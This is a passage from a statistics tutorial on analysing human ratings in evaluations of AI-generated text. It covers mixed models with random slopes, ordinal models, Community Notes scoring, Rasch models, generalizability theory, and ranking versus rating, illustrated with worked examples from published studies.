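The intercepts-only model's standard error is no larger than the t-test's, although the model looks more sophisticated. Its intercepts account for rater generosity and item difficulty, which the t-test had already removed by subtraction, and it treats the remaining variation as independent noise. The standard error of 0.022 assumes that raters don't particularly like or dislike the notes on particular posts. If they did, it would be somewhat higher. If two systems were equally good on average and the slopes varied this much, the model would give a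 significant result in about a quarter of studies.

The nested notation gives a standard error of about 0.033, as does the t-test on rater averages, because both treat each rater as having rated a different set of posts. The two t-tests on averages are essentially the pair that researchers adopted after Clark, and both give standard errors that are too small here.

A difference of 0.17 would still be statistically significant after the correction. It is 4.3 times the standard error of 0.040, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.25, compared with 0.12 to 0.22 for the naive test. Drawing posts at random gives some posts more raters than others, but this raises the standard error only to 0.041.

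Whether the result stays significant does not depend much on the invented figures. Suppose the overall standard deviation of 0.536 is right but all the variation comes from raters, so that each person favours one kind of note by the same amount on all 12 posts. The standard error is then 0.536/√42 = 0.083, and a difference of 0.17 is still just significant (p = 0.046). The overall figure is also plausible. If De and colleagues calculated the intervals for their two averages in the usual way, the ratings had standard deviations of about 0.38 and 0.45. The differences would then have a standard deviation of 0.59 if the two ratings in a pair were uncorrelated, and a smaller one if they were positively correlated. Even in the very unfavourable case where all the variation comes from raters, the result would be near the borderline of significance. The evidence that the Supernotes did better is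 therefore strong, though weaker than the naive test implies.

Smaller leads are more fragile. A difference of 0.06 is 2.5 naive standard errors, which is significant, but only 1.5 of the corrected ones.

The formula can also be used to compare ways of collecting more ratings. If all 42 people rated both notes on all 100 posts, the study would have 4,200 pairs instead of 504, but the standard error would fall only from 0.040 to 0.035. Recruiting another 42 people to rate 12 posts each would reduce it to 0.033 with far fewer ratings. With 100 posts, the standard error cannot fall below 0.025, however many people take part. Judd and colleagues likewise note that power levels off as participants increase if the number of targets (their word for items) stays fixed.

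### Whether item differences matter in a paired design

Raaijmakers and Schrijnemakers (1999) argue in *How to deal with 'the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy'* that researchers often do not need a separate analysis of items, because matching or counterbalancing already controls for the differences between them. A paired rating study matches items perfectly, since both systems respond to the same post.

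That argument covers item intercepts but not item slopes. When both systems get the same 100 posts, neither gets easier ones, but the sample may still contain unusually many posts on which one system does well, such as posts about medicine. Another 100 posts might then give a different result.

Whether this matters depends on the claim. As Wolsiefer explains, treating stimuli as fixed means a result extends to new participants only if they see the same stimuli. That may be enough for a company choosing between two systems on a fixed list of its own prompts. But De and colleagues wanted to know how Supernotes would do on the platform, where every post is new, so their analysis needed to allow for item slopes.

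### Ordinal mixed models

The argument about slopes does not depend on averaging scores. Adding the same random effects to ordinal regression gives an ordinal mixed model:

P(*Y*ᵣᵢₛ ≤ *k*) = *F*(τₖ − β₁*x*ₛ − *u*ᵣ − *w*ᵢ − *a*ᵣ*x*ₛ − *b*ᵢ*x*ₛ)

There is no β₀, because the thresholds τₖ set the overall level, and no separate residual, because the curve *F* describes the remaining variation. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, recommend this kind of model for ratings of generated text. In Christensen's ordinal package, the command is

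```
clmm(rating ~ system + (1 + system | rater) + (1 + system | item))
```

An ordinal mixed model handles generous raters better than a linear one. In a linear model, someone who rates nearly everything "helpful" appears to have an unusually small preference between systems. The ordinal model can fit the same ratings by placing that person's impressions of both systems far above the top threshold, with the usual gap between them.

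β₁ is now the shift for a given rater and item, which, unlike in a linear model, is larger than the shift in the ratings of the whole population. If rater and item intercepts each have a standard deviation of 1 on the logistic scale, a β₁ of 0.9 corresponds to a population shift of about 0.69, and the odds ratio falls from 2.46 to about 2.0. An analyst who wants the percentage of "helpful" ratings in the population should therefore average the predictions over many simulated raters and items, rather than calculate them for one typical rater and item.

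A random slope corrects the standard error only for the effect it allows to vary. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had six language models rate from 1 to 7 how acceptable it would be to break a moral norm for the greater good. The ratings were higher after a group discussion than when a model answered alone (a shift of 0.31, standard error 0.046). Their ordinal model gave each dilemma an intercept and a slope for repeated trials, but no slope for group discussion. If discussion moved the ratings much more on some dilemmas than on others, the standard error of 0.046 is too small.

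### The dispute over maximal models

Barr and colleagues recommend the maximal model, which includes every random intercept and slope that the design allows. They surveyed 20 articles that used mixed models in one psycholinguistics journal. Only three used the maximal model, six included only random intercepts, five chose their random effects based on the data, and six gave no information about them. Intercepts-only models remain common in AI research. For example, *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised language models, collected 16 ratings from each participant and used a model with a random intercept for each participant but no random slope.

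The case for the maximal model rests on simulations in which 24 participants each saw both conditions and every item appeared in both. When there was no true difference, intercepts-only models gave significant results in 44% of studies with 12 items and 50% of studies with 24. Maximal models did so in about 6% of studies in both cases. Adding items made the intercepts-only models worse because it reduced their standard errors without making those standard errors more accurate. After a correction for false positives, intercepts-only models also had less power than maximal ones, 53% against 59% with 24 items.

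The rate depends on how much the slopes vary, so it will not be near 50% in every study. Barr and colleagues drew the slope variances from the same range as the residual variance, so the effect of condition differed a great deal between people and between items. The slopes invented for the Supernotes data vary less, and the rate there was about 25%. Intercepts-only models do little harm when slopes barely vary.

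Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models*, accept that leaving out slopes can produce false positives. They object that a maximal model can lose power by estimating negligible variation, and they prefer to keep only the random effects that the data support. Barr and colleagues had already warned in 2013 that small studies often fail to detect slopes that do vary, so choosing slopes based on the data can remove one that should stay in the model. In their simulations with no slope variation, the maximal model lost only a little power, and the loss shrank as the number of items grew.

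Much of the disagreement concerns complicated designs. A model with *n* random effects per rater (intercept and slopes) has *n*(*n* + 1)/2 variances and correlations to estimate for raters, and as many again for items. With two systems, that means three parameters for raters and three for items, which is manageable. With six systems, it means 21 for each group, which is too many for most rating studies. Critics of the maximal rule, including Douglas Bates, one of lme4's developers, argue that such models usually fail to converge because they are too complex for the data, not because the software is poor.

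*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) shows how the data can limit the complexity of a mixed-effects model. The study examined what makes people and AI judges prefer one answer to another. For a larger dataset, it fitted slopes for several features of the answers, such as differences in their citations. A smaller dataset had 169 observations and answers from only two AI models, so the analysis of human preferences used only one random intercept, for the eight academic fields of the questions.

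Barr and colleagues have the better argument when comparing two systems. The slopes for the difference between systems determine the standard error of that difference, so an analyst should keep them unless good evidence shows they are negligible. With many systems, some simplification is unavoidable, as the critics say. Even then, the analyst should simplify other parts of the model first, or compare the most important pair of systems in a separate model that keeps the slopes.

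The evidence for ordinal mixed models is weaker. Barr and colleagues simulated continuous measurements, such as reaction times, and warn that maximal models converge less easily for categorical answers. A category contains less information than a measured time, particularly when nearly everyone gives the same answer. Barr and colleagues concede that choosing random effects from the data may be easier to justify in such cases.

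### Singular fits

A fit is singular when the software estimates a random effect's variance as zero or a correlation as exactly 1 or −1. This often happens when there are few raters or few ratings from each. A small sample can produce a slope variance of zero by chance, even when raters disagree about the systems. The zero estimate still removes the slope's contribution to the standard error. If both slope variances in the Supernotes example were estimated as zero, the model would give much the same answer as the intercepts-only version.

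The natural response to a warning about a singular fit is to delete slopes until it disappears, but this can remove the terms that matter most. A safer first step is to drop the correlations between intercepts and slopes, which lme4 does with a double bar:

```
score ~ system + (1 + system || rater) + (1 + system || item)
```

The analyst should code the systems as −½ and ½, because this formula's results depend on the coding. In simulations by Barr and colleagues, models without correlations had almost the same false-positive rates as maximal ones. Dropping the rater and item intercepts also worked nearly as well when every rater and item had both systems, because those intercepts cancel.

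A t-test on the raters' average differences, one per rater, is a useful check on the mixed model. It ignores item slopes, but it still reflects the variation between raters when the model's fit is singular. If the t-test's standard error is clearly larger than the mixed model's, the model has probably underestimated that variation.

### Degrees of freedom and very few raters

The standard error is an estimate, and an imprecise one when there are few raters. A t-test allows for this through its degrees of freedom, which reflect how much information there is about the variation. With fewer degrees of freedom, the difference must be a larger multiple of its standard error to be significant.

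A mixed model estimates several variances from different numbers of raters, items and ratings, so its degrees of freedom have no single obvious value. Satterthwaite's approximation provides one. The package lme4 reports a *t* value without a p-value, and Howcroft and Rieser used the add-on lmerTest to approximate the degrees of freedom. They note that Card and colleagues had instead compared lme4's *t* values with a normal distribution, which lme4's developers advise against.

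The choice hardly matters for a study like the Supernotes experiment. With the invented standard deviations, the approximation gives about 75 degrees of freedom, so the difference must be at least 1.99 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level, rather than the 1.96 for a normal distribution.

It matters a lot when a few experts do all the rating. Suppose three experts rate both notes on all 100 posts, with the same standard deviations as before. The standard error is

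√(0.15²/3 + 0.25²/100 + 0.45²/300) = 0.094

and there are only about 2.3 degrees of freedom. The difference must be about 3.8 standard errors, or 0.36, to be significant. A normal curve would put the requirement at 0.18. More posts would barely help, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only three experts.

Ordinal mixed models are difficult to use with only a few raters. The p-values in the `clmm` summary rely on a normal approximation that doesn't account for the number of raters, so with three experts they can be far too small. A Bayesian model with a prior for how much raters vary is one alternative, but with so few raters the prior will strongly influence the result.

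The analyst can also treat the three experts as fixed and estimate the average difference for them alone. This removes the rater term and reduces the standard error to √(0.25²/100 + 0.45²/300) = 0.036. A lead of 0.17 would then be clear evidence that these three people find the new notes more helpful on posts of this kind, but it would not show that other experts would agree.

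## Estimating item quality and rater leniency together

A study that compares two systems treats differences between raters as noise. Other analyses need a score for each item, even though different people judged different items. For example, a platform must decide which notes to publish, and an examiner must mark every essay. One tradition therefore treats each rater as a measuring instrument whose error can be corrected. The analyst estimates each rater's leniency and subtracts it from their ratings, as one would correct a kitchen scale that reads 20 grams too high.

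Estimating item quality and rater leniency together requires overlap between the items that raters score. If Ann and Ben never rate the same item, and no chain of shared items connects them through other raters, we cannot tell from the data whether Ann is more lenient than Ben or saw better items.

### How Community Notes scores a note

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the algorithm that decides which notes X displays. (Birdwatch was the earlier name of Community Notes.) It predicts the rating that rater *u* gives note *n* as

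*r*ᵤₙ = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| μ | general tendency of all raters to find notes helpful |
| *i*ᵤ | the rater's leniency |
| *i*ₙ | the note's helpfulness score |
| *f*ᵤ, *f*ₙ | positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints |

The first three terms resemble the average and random intercepts of a linear mixed model. The last term is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways, so it accounts for the part of a rating that comes from a shared outlook. The algorithm infers viewpoints from patterns in the ratings, without any information about anyone's politics, and they run roughly from left to right. Recommender systems use the same kind of model to predict what a particular user will like, but X ranks notes by *i*ₙ, the part that is the same for every rater.

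The 2022 version coded ratings as 0 or 1, and the current one uses 0, 0.5 and 1. According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), the main rule as of November 2026 requires a note to have a score of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5, and to pass further checks, such as a minimum surplus of helpful over unhelpful ratings. Since late 2025, a second model has also been able to publish notes with fewer ratings.

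### Two notes with the same average

Suppose the same 40 people rate two notes. Thirty have a viewpoint of −1 and ten have a viewpoint of +1. All are equally lenient (*i*ᵤ = 0), and μ is 0.2.

| Note | 30 raters at −1 | 10 raters at +1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridging | 15 helpful, 15 somewhat helpful | 5 helpful, 5 somewhat helpful | 0.75 |
| Partisan | 30 helpful | 10 not helpful | 0.75 |

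Both groups give the bridging note an average of 0.75, so its viewpoint is 0 and its score is 0.75 − 0.2 = 0.55. For the partisan note, the model must predict 1 in the first group and 0 in the second:

0.2 + *i*ₙ − *f*ₙ = 1

0.2 + *i*ₙ + *f*ₙ = 0

The solution is *i*ₙ = 0.3 and *f*ₙ = −0.5. The score represents how a rater in the middle of the viewpoint scale would respond. Three quarters of the raters shared the partisan note's viewpoint, and the algorithm corrects for that imbalance.

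With 20 raters on each side, there would be no imbalance to correct. The partisan note would average 0.5 and still score 0.3, as would a note that all 40 people called "somewhat helpful". Because a divisive note and a mediocre one can have the same score, the rule also limits the note's viewpoint.

Using a single scale of viewpoints is also a simplification. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) explains that the algorithm uses only one scale to avoid overfitting, while *Two Fault Lines* (2026) refits the model with two.

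### The penalty for having few ratings

The scores of 0.55 and 0.3 leave out one feature of the algorithm. It minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large values, and the penalty is five times as heavy for intercepts as for viewpoints. Laprevotte shows that the intercept penalty has the same effect as giving every note about nine imaginary ratings with a value of zero:

*i*ₙ = *r̄* × *k*/(*k* + 8.97)

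Here *k* is the number of ratings, and *r̄* is their average after subtracting the raters' leniency, the viewpoint term and μ. With both penalties, the bridging note scores 0.42, just enough to be published, and the partisan note scores 0.24. If only 20 people had rated the bridging note, in the same proportions, it would score 0.35 and would not be published.

With ten ratings, *r̄* has to reach 0.76, which requires almost unanimous approval. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the platform, put the effective minimum at about ten ratings. Of the notes still waiting for a verdict, 54% had fewer than that.

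Laprevotte objects that this makes reaching the threshold depend on how much attention a note gets as well as on its quality. Among 529,847 undecided notes that passed the other main checks, a third would have reached 0.40 without the penalty. An alternative rule, which compares a note's ratings with those of notes X published earlier, would have added 35,945 notes over about ten months. When X showed notes to randomly chosen users, 85.8% of their verdicts on these extra notes were "helpful", against 86.5% for notes published only under X's rule. The penalty seems to hold back many notes that readers would like. But both figures are below the 90.8% for all the notes X published, so the extra notes are not as good as X's typical ones.

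Laprevotte also objects that a favourable rating can lower a note's score. One more "somewhat helpful" from a rater at −1 would reduce the bridging note's score from 0.425 to 0.422, although the rating's value of 0.5 is well above μ. Any average falls when someone adds a value below it, so this is hardly a defect in a measure of quality. It is more of a problem when the score determines whether a note is published, because a mildly supportive reader could cause the note to disappear.

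In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) simulated the Community Notes algorithm. They found that it suppressed a substantial share of helpful notes and was highly sensitive to biased raters.

The penalty also affects researchers who use the score as an outcome. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) used it to study whether AI-drafted notes improve when contributors suggest changes. If one version of a note has more ratings than another, it can score higher without being better.

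### AI-written notes on the live platform

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, faced this problem when they tested an AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. The AI wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and people wrote 1,332 notes on the same set of posts. X labelled the AI notes as AI-written, whereas the Supernotes experiment did not label any notes.

AI writers could respond to a post only after enough users had flagged it. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI note. The AI notes received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes, so the penalty reduced the AI scores more.

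Li and Bakker therefore kept only the raters who had rated every note on a post, and ran the scoring algorithm again on their ratings. All the notes on a post then had the same judges and the same number of ratings. This left 13,721 ratings of 1,674 notes on 663 posts, or about eight ratings per note. They compared the new scores with a linear mixed model that gave each post its own intercept:

```
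score ~ AI + (1 | post)
```

| Outcome | AI notes | Human notes | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, all ratings | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Reached helpful status, all ratings | 13.1% | 18.0% | < 0.001 |
| Score, shared raters | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.010 |
| Would reach helpful status, shared raters | 2.4% | 1.9% | not significant |

The model's estimate of the AI lead, shown in the third row, is 0.019, a little less than the gap between the two averages. The formula has no random slope for posts, but this matters less here than in a study with many ratings per post and system. Nearly every post had a single AI note, so much of the post-to-post variation in the AI lead ends up in the residual, which the standard error reflects.

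A separate model of all 108,169 individual ratings gave a much larger lead of 0.104 for a rater in the middle of the viewpoint scale. The published coefficients imply a lead of 0.100 for a rater at −0.5 and only 0.013 for one at +0.5.

The 0.104 figure comes partly from comparing different people's ratings of notes on different posts, because about half the posts had no human note. A stricter comparison uses only people who rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post. Across 21,978 such comparisons, raters scored the two notes equally 71.0% of the time, the AI note higher 15.8% of the time and the human note higher 13.2% of the time. If the rating gaps were similar in size in both directions, the AI notes' average lead was only between 0.013 and 0.026.

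Other checks gave mixed results. When Li and Bakker compared AI notes with human notes written within 30 minutes of them, the AI notes scored 0.041 higher (p = 0.033). With a 60-minute limit, the difference was 0.023 (p = 0.089). When they compared the platform's original scores and gave each post equal weight, the AI note scored higher in only 46.4% of pairs (interval 42.8% to 50.1%), though those scores' penalty for having few ratings put AI notes at a disadvantage.

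The AI notes were probably slightly more helpful than human notes on the same posts, but the evidence for a lead as large as 0.104 is weak. AI writers have since become central to the platform. Miller and colleagues found that in June 2026 their own AI writer produced 52% of the notes that reached helpful status.

### Many-facet Rasch models

Educational testing has a longer tradition of calibrating raters. Rasch models, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, put the difficulty of test questions and the ability of the people answering them on one scale. The many-facet version adds the severity of the raters. For a single helpfulness question, it is

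ln(P(*k*)/P(*k* − 1)) = θ − α − τₖ

where θ is the note's helpfulness, α is the rater's severity and τₖ is the threshold between categories *k* − 1 and *k*. With several questions, the model also subtracts a difficulty for each one. This is an adjacent-category model rather than a cumulative one.

Suppose a note has θ = 0.5 and the thresholds are −0.5 and 0.5.

| Rater | Not helpful | Somewhat helpful | Helpful | Average score |
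|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (α = −1) | 4% | 26% | 71% | 0.84 |
| Severe (α = 1) | 42% | 42% | 16% | 0.37 |

A raw average would make the note look excellent or poor depending on who rated it. The model attributes the difference in ratings to the raters and estimates a single θ for the note.

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) used this method in *Rating the Raters* to compare AI raters with people. In their data, 11,143 people had answered ten questions about how hateful social media comments were, and nine language models answered the same questions. The researchers fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values estimated from the human answers, which put the AI raters' severity on the human scale. A more severe rater here is less likely to call a given comment hateful. All nine models were less severe than the median person. In a larger set of 33 models, the more capable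 ones tended to be more severe (correlation 0.52).

These results show that one correction per rater may not be enough. Of the 90 combinations of model and question, 30 departed significantly from what the model's overall severity predicted. Asking the questions in reverse order also made four of the nine models significantly more severe. The results concern hatefulness, so they do not show whether AI raters are generous or harsh about helpfulness.

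The study also found disordered thresholds, where τ₂ is lower than τ₁, on several questions about extreme hatred. If the thresholds in the helpfulness example were 0.5 and −0.5, a rater whose severity equalled the note's helpfulness would answer "not helpful" 38% of the time, "somewhat helpful" 23% and "helpful" 38%. The middle category would not be the most likely answer for any note. Measures of agreement may not reveal disordered thresholds. The AI raters agreed well about whether comments called for violence, even though their thresholds for that question were out of order.

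Disordered thresholds show that raters seldom use a category, but the raters may still understand its place in the order. The cumulative link model gave almost the same split of answers with its thresholds in the right order and close together. Rasch analysts often treat disordered thresholds as a fault in the question and merge categories, which may be an overreaction.

Researchers in the Rasch tradition require data to fit the model, and treat a poor fit as evidence of a problem with the raters or questions. This makes sense when designing an exam. But people can have good reasons to disagree about how helpful a note is, and a poor fit may just reflect that disagreement.

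### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory asks how far item scores would hold up with other raters. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, explains it with simulated data, in which three human raters each score 120 English learners' written requests from 0 to 5. A linear mixed model splits the variance of the scores into components:

| Source | Variance |
|---|---|
| real differences between requests | 0.871 |
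| differences in the raters' severity | 0.145 |
| disagreement about particular requests, and other error | 0.391 |

Reliability is the share of the variance in the final scores that comes from real differences between items. Averaging over *n* raters divides the error by *n*:

reliability = 0.871/(0.871 + 0.391/*n*)

One rater gives 0.871/1.262 = 0.69. Three give 0.871/(0.871 + 0.130) = 0.87.

The formula leaves out severity because the same three people score every request. A severe rater lowers all the scores equally, so the ranking doesn't change. If different people score different requests, or if scores are compared with a pass mark, severity counts as error too. The error variance is then 0.145 + 0.391 = 0.536, and the reliability drops to 0.62 for one rater and 0.83 for three.

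Real helpfulness ratings can be far less consistent. Li and Bakker's model of individual ratings implies variances of 0.0384 between notes, 0.0256 between raters and 0.0924 for the residual. Different people rate different notes on X, so the rater and residual variances both count as error. A single rating therefore has a reliability of 0.0384/0.1564 = 0.25. The mean of ten ratings has a reliability of 0.76, and reaching 0.90 takes 28 ratings. These figures are approximate because X's raters choose what to rate and the model had already removed the average effects of AI authorship and viewpoint. Even with unreliable item scores, a study can compare two systems precisely if it has many items, because the errors average out.

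The Community Notes algorithm multiplies *r̄* by *k*/(*k* + 8.97), where *k* is the number of ratings. This penalty has the same form as the reliability of an average of *k* ratings, *k*/(*k* + *c*), where *c* is the error variance of one rating divided by the variance between items. Once leniency is subtracted, Li and Bakker's variances give *c* = 0.0924/0.0384 = 2.4, so X penalises notes with few ratings more heavily than this estimate of the noise would justify. That may be sensible, because the penalty also makes it harder for a few coordinated accounts to get a note published.

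The theory can also count AI models and the wording of their prompts as sources of error. In Kishore's simulation, agreement between repeated scores from one AI model with one prompt was about 0.93, but the reliability of a single score was only 0.74 when other models and prompts counted as equally acceptable. Running the same model and prompt five times raised that reliability to 0.78, while one run of each of two models with two prompts gave 0.88. Kishore chose the variances in advance, so the results illustrate the method but are not evidence about actual models.

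High reliability can also hide a shared bias. Kishore made the simulated AI raters favour longer answers, and the analysis counted this preference as a real difference between requests. The bias became visible only in a comparison with the human scores.

### What each method assumes about spacing

The Community Notes algorithm and generalizability theory both do arithmetic on the scores, so their results depend on how answers are mapped to scores. If "somewhat helpful" counted as 0.3 and nothing else changed, the bridging note's score would fall from 0.42 to 0.35, below the threshold, while the partisan note's would stay the same. X can defend equal steps as a policy about what a partly helpful note is worth. Kishore acknowledges that generalizability theory assumes interval scores, and advises checking the results against an ordinal mixed model when the scale is short and many answers are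 at either end. Helpfulness questions with three categories often meet both conditions.

Rasch models estimate the thresholds from the data, but they still score the answers in equal steps. In the numerator of the formula for an answer's probability, θ appears twice for "helpful", once for "somewhat helpful" and not at all for "not helpful". Multiplying the probabilities for all the raters adds these counts together, so the estimate of θ depends on a note's answers only through their total. One "helpful" and one "not helpful" rating therefore count as much as two "somewhat helpful" ratings, however uneven the thresholds are.

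When the same people rate two notes, a Rasch model therefore always ranks the notes in the same order as their average ratings, with answers scored 0, 0.5 and 1. The thresholds affect only how far apart the notes' estimates are. The bridging and partisan notes both have a total of 60 steps, so they get the same θ. An analyst who wants adjusted item scores that don't assume equal steps can use the item intercepts from a cumulative link mixed model, which depend on the full pattern of answers.

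## Asking raters to choose instead of rate

Some researchers think the problems with ratings come from the rating question itself, and would ask people to compare outputs directly instead. A rater can choose the better of two outputs, rank several from best to worst, or pick only the best and worst of a set. The analyst then doesn't have to assign a number to "somewhat helpful", and a generous rater can't mark every output highly. Ratings are still more common, however. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (Steen and Markert, 2021) surveyed 58 papers in which people judged new summarisation systems. Likert items appeared in 32 of them, choices between two outputs in ten, full rankings in nine and best-and-worst questions in six.

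### What averaging assumes about preferences

*The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) makes the main theoretical case against averaging ratings. It uses utility theory, which economists use to describe choices under uncertainty. A system is like a lottery whose prizes are texts, because nobody knows which text it will produce next. A text's utility is how good the rater finds it. Averaging the ratings estimates the system's expected utility, and ranking systems by their averages assumes that people prefer the system with the higher expected utility.

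People's choices fit that pattern only under certain conditions. One is independence, which means that if someone prefers system X to system Y, mixing the same share of a third system into both should not change the preference. In Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's counterexample, the third system sometimes produces offensive text, so a company may have to withdraw both mixtures, and it no longer matters which was better. But this example is about how a company picks a product. The company can reject any system that produces offensive text and compare the averages of the rest.

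Their argument about rounding applies more directly to ratings. Suppose a rater's utilities run from 0 to 5, and the rater rounds each one up to get a rating from 1 to 5. Then

average rating = average utility + average amount added by rounding.

Average ratings put two systems in the wrong order if rounding up raises the worse system's average enough to overtake the better system's. For example, if every output of X has a utility of 2.9, its average rating is 3. If half of Y's outputs have a utility of 2.1 and half 3.1, their ratings are 3 and 4. Y then has the higher average rating (3.5 against 3) but the lower average utility (2.6 against 2.9). Rounding up adds less than one step to a rating, so it can reverse the order only if the systems' average utilities are less than one step apart, as those of a new system and its predecessor often are.

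The mathematics is correct, but the reversal depends on rounding adding more to one system's average score than to the other's. That happens here because each system's outputs have only one or two levels of quality. When quality varies smoothly, rounding adds about half a step to both systems. For example, if utilities follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of half a step, away from the ends of the scale, rounding adds between 0.497 and 0.503 of a step on average. Reversals are therefore unlikely on a seven-point scale with varied outputs. They are more likely when most outputs fall into one wide category, which happens more easily with three categories.

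Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also object to averaging across raters, because one person may use only the scores from 0 to 10 on a 100-point scale and another only those from 90 to 100. A paired design removes that difference in level but not differences in range. Someone who spreads ratings over 100 points has ten times as much influence on the average difference as someone who uses only ten.

They recommend continuous scales with examples of the best and worst possible outputs at the ends. This can work for translation, but a story prompt has no single best answer.

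### Asking about whole systems

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also object to asking raters to choose between individual outputs. A system can win most comparisons and fail disastrously in the others, and people differ on how much the failures matter. They propose asking raters to compare the systems instead. Each rater reads several outputs from systems X and Y, then estimates the chance, from 0 to 100%, that X is the better writer. The analyst averages the estimates and tests whether the mean differs from 50%. An ordinary t-test is suitable because each rater gives one number per pair of systems.

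In their experiment, 90 online workers each read stories written for five prompts by people and by four sizes of the language model GPT-3 (from smallest to largest, Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci). The workers rated the stories from 1 to 5 and answered the new question.

| Comparison | Average estimated chance that the first is better | Difference in average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Babbage and Ada | 69% (p < 0.01) | 0.64 (p < 0.01) |
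| Curie and Babbage | 63% (p < 0.01) | 0.32 (not significant) |
| Davinci and Curie | 57.5% (p < 0.01) | 0.24 (not significant) |
| people and Ada | 58% (p < 0.10) | 0.82 (p < 0.01) |
| people and Davinci | 54% (not significant) | −0.39 (p < 0.10) |

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky expected the first four comparisons to show a difference and the last to show none. By their count, the new question gave all five expected results and the ratings gave only two. But they treated p-values below 0.10 as significant. At the usual 0.05 level, the new question gives four expected results and the ratings give three, because the difference between people and Ada is no longer significant with the new question, and Davinci's lead over people is no longer significant with the ratings.

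The average ratings also put the four models in the expected order. The experiment therefore suggests that the new question is better at detecting small differences, but it doesn't show that ratings reverse anyone's preferences. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky deny that low power explains the non-significant ratings, because they calculate a power near 1 for every test, even at the 0.001 level. That is hard to reconcile with the table, because differences large enough for a test to detect almost every time at that level should have been significant here.

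The new question measures how sure people are that one system is better, but not how much better it is. In a similar experiment with images, people were surprisingly confident after seeing one example from each system, so Ethayarajh and Jurafsky advise showing at least four.

### Rating and ranking the same summaries

Steen and Markert compared rating and ranking using five summaries of each of 100 news articles. For each article, four summaries came from AI systems and one was a reference summary. For each task, 60 people judged either how coherent or how repetitive the summaries were. In one version of the study, people rated the summaries from 1 to 7, and in the other they ranked the five summaries of each article, with no ties allowed. Three people judged each summary.

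| Task | Measure | Rating | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | agreement on individual summaries | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| Coherence | consistency of system scores | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Repetition | agreement on individual summaries | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Repetition | consistency of system scores | 0.95 | 0.91 |

Agreement here means Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Consistency is the correlation between the systems' scores in two halves of the data that share no raters or articles.

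Ranking probably helped with coherence because it removes differences in how generously raters score. If Ann rates five summaries 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3 and Ben rates them 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, their scores differ by two points on every summary, but they rank the summaries identically.

Most of the repetition ratings were 7, for no repetition at all. This is a ceiling effect, where too many answers are at the top of the scale for it to separate the outputs. Suppose four summaries have no repetition and one has a lot. Ann and Ben can both rate them 7, 7, 7, 7 and 3, in perfect agreement. If they have to rank them instead, both put the repetitive one last but must order the other four arbitrarily. They then agree on the four pairs that include the repetitive summary and, on average, on half of the other six, or seven pairs out of ten. Raters in the study complained that the summaries were hard to rank.

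A ceiling on the rating scale can also hide real differences. In the Supernotes study, participants who had rated both notes "helpful" still chose the Supernote 69% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if they had chosen arbitrarily. If raters may be unable to tell some outputs apart, a "no difference" option means they don't have to make up a preference.

The format affected the consistency of system scores much less than it affected agreement on individual summaries. Averaging over 60 people and comparing systems on the same articles already removes most of the effect of some raters being more generous than others. An analyst with a paired design therefore gains less from ranking than the rise from 0.22 to 0.43 suggests. Ranking saved rater time on coherence, but on repetition it took more time than rating to reach the same reliability.

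### Best-worst scaling and finer scales

In best-worst scaling, a rater sees several outputs, usually four, and picks the best and the worst. If A is best and D is worst, the analyst knows the order of five of the six pairs, all except B and C. An output's score is the percentage of times raters picked it as best minus the percentage of times they picked it as worst.

In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) had online workers judge how positive 3,207 English words and phrases were. When both methods used the same number of answers, the rankings from two halves of the data correlated at 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for a nine-point scale. Three best-worst answers per term were as reliable as ten ratings.

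A best-worst answer takes longer than a rating, though. *Baby Bear* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that it takes about 4.5 times as long as choosing a category. At that rate, three best-worst answers would take as long as 13.5 ratings, which would more than cancel the saving. The estimate comes from a different task, so this is only a rough guide.

Han and colleagues also tested whether a finer scale helps. Workers judged how positive 100 product reviews were, using either seven ordered categories or a slider. Both formats had the same reliability for a single rating (0.74) and the same correlation with the reviewers' own star ratings (0.88). The slider was quicker, and single slider ratings came closer to a ranking built from repeated best-worst questions. This modestly supports the continuous scales that Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend. The study did not test a three-category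 scale, which has more room for improvement.

### Comparisons on language-model outputs

Ratings and choices can seem to conflict badly. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both for 500 pairs of language model answers. They turned each pair of ratings into a preference or a tie, and the result matched the direct choice only 41% of the time.

In most of the mismatches, one format gave a tie and the other a preference. This happened in 45% of cases, while the two formats favoured opposite answers in only 14%. Counting each one-sided tie as half a match raises agreement to 63%. By the same scoring, one person's choices matched the majority choice of three others 62.7% of the time, so ratings and choices disagreed about as much as different people answering the same question.

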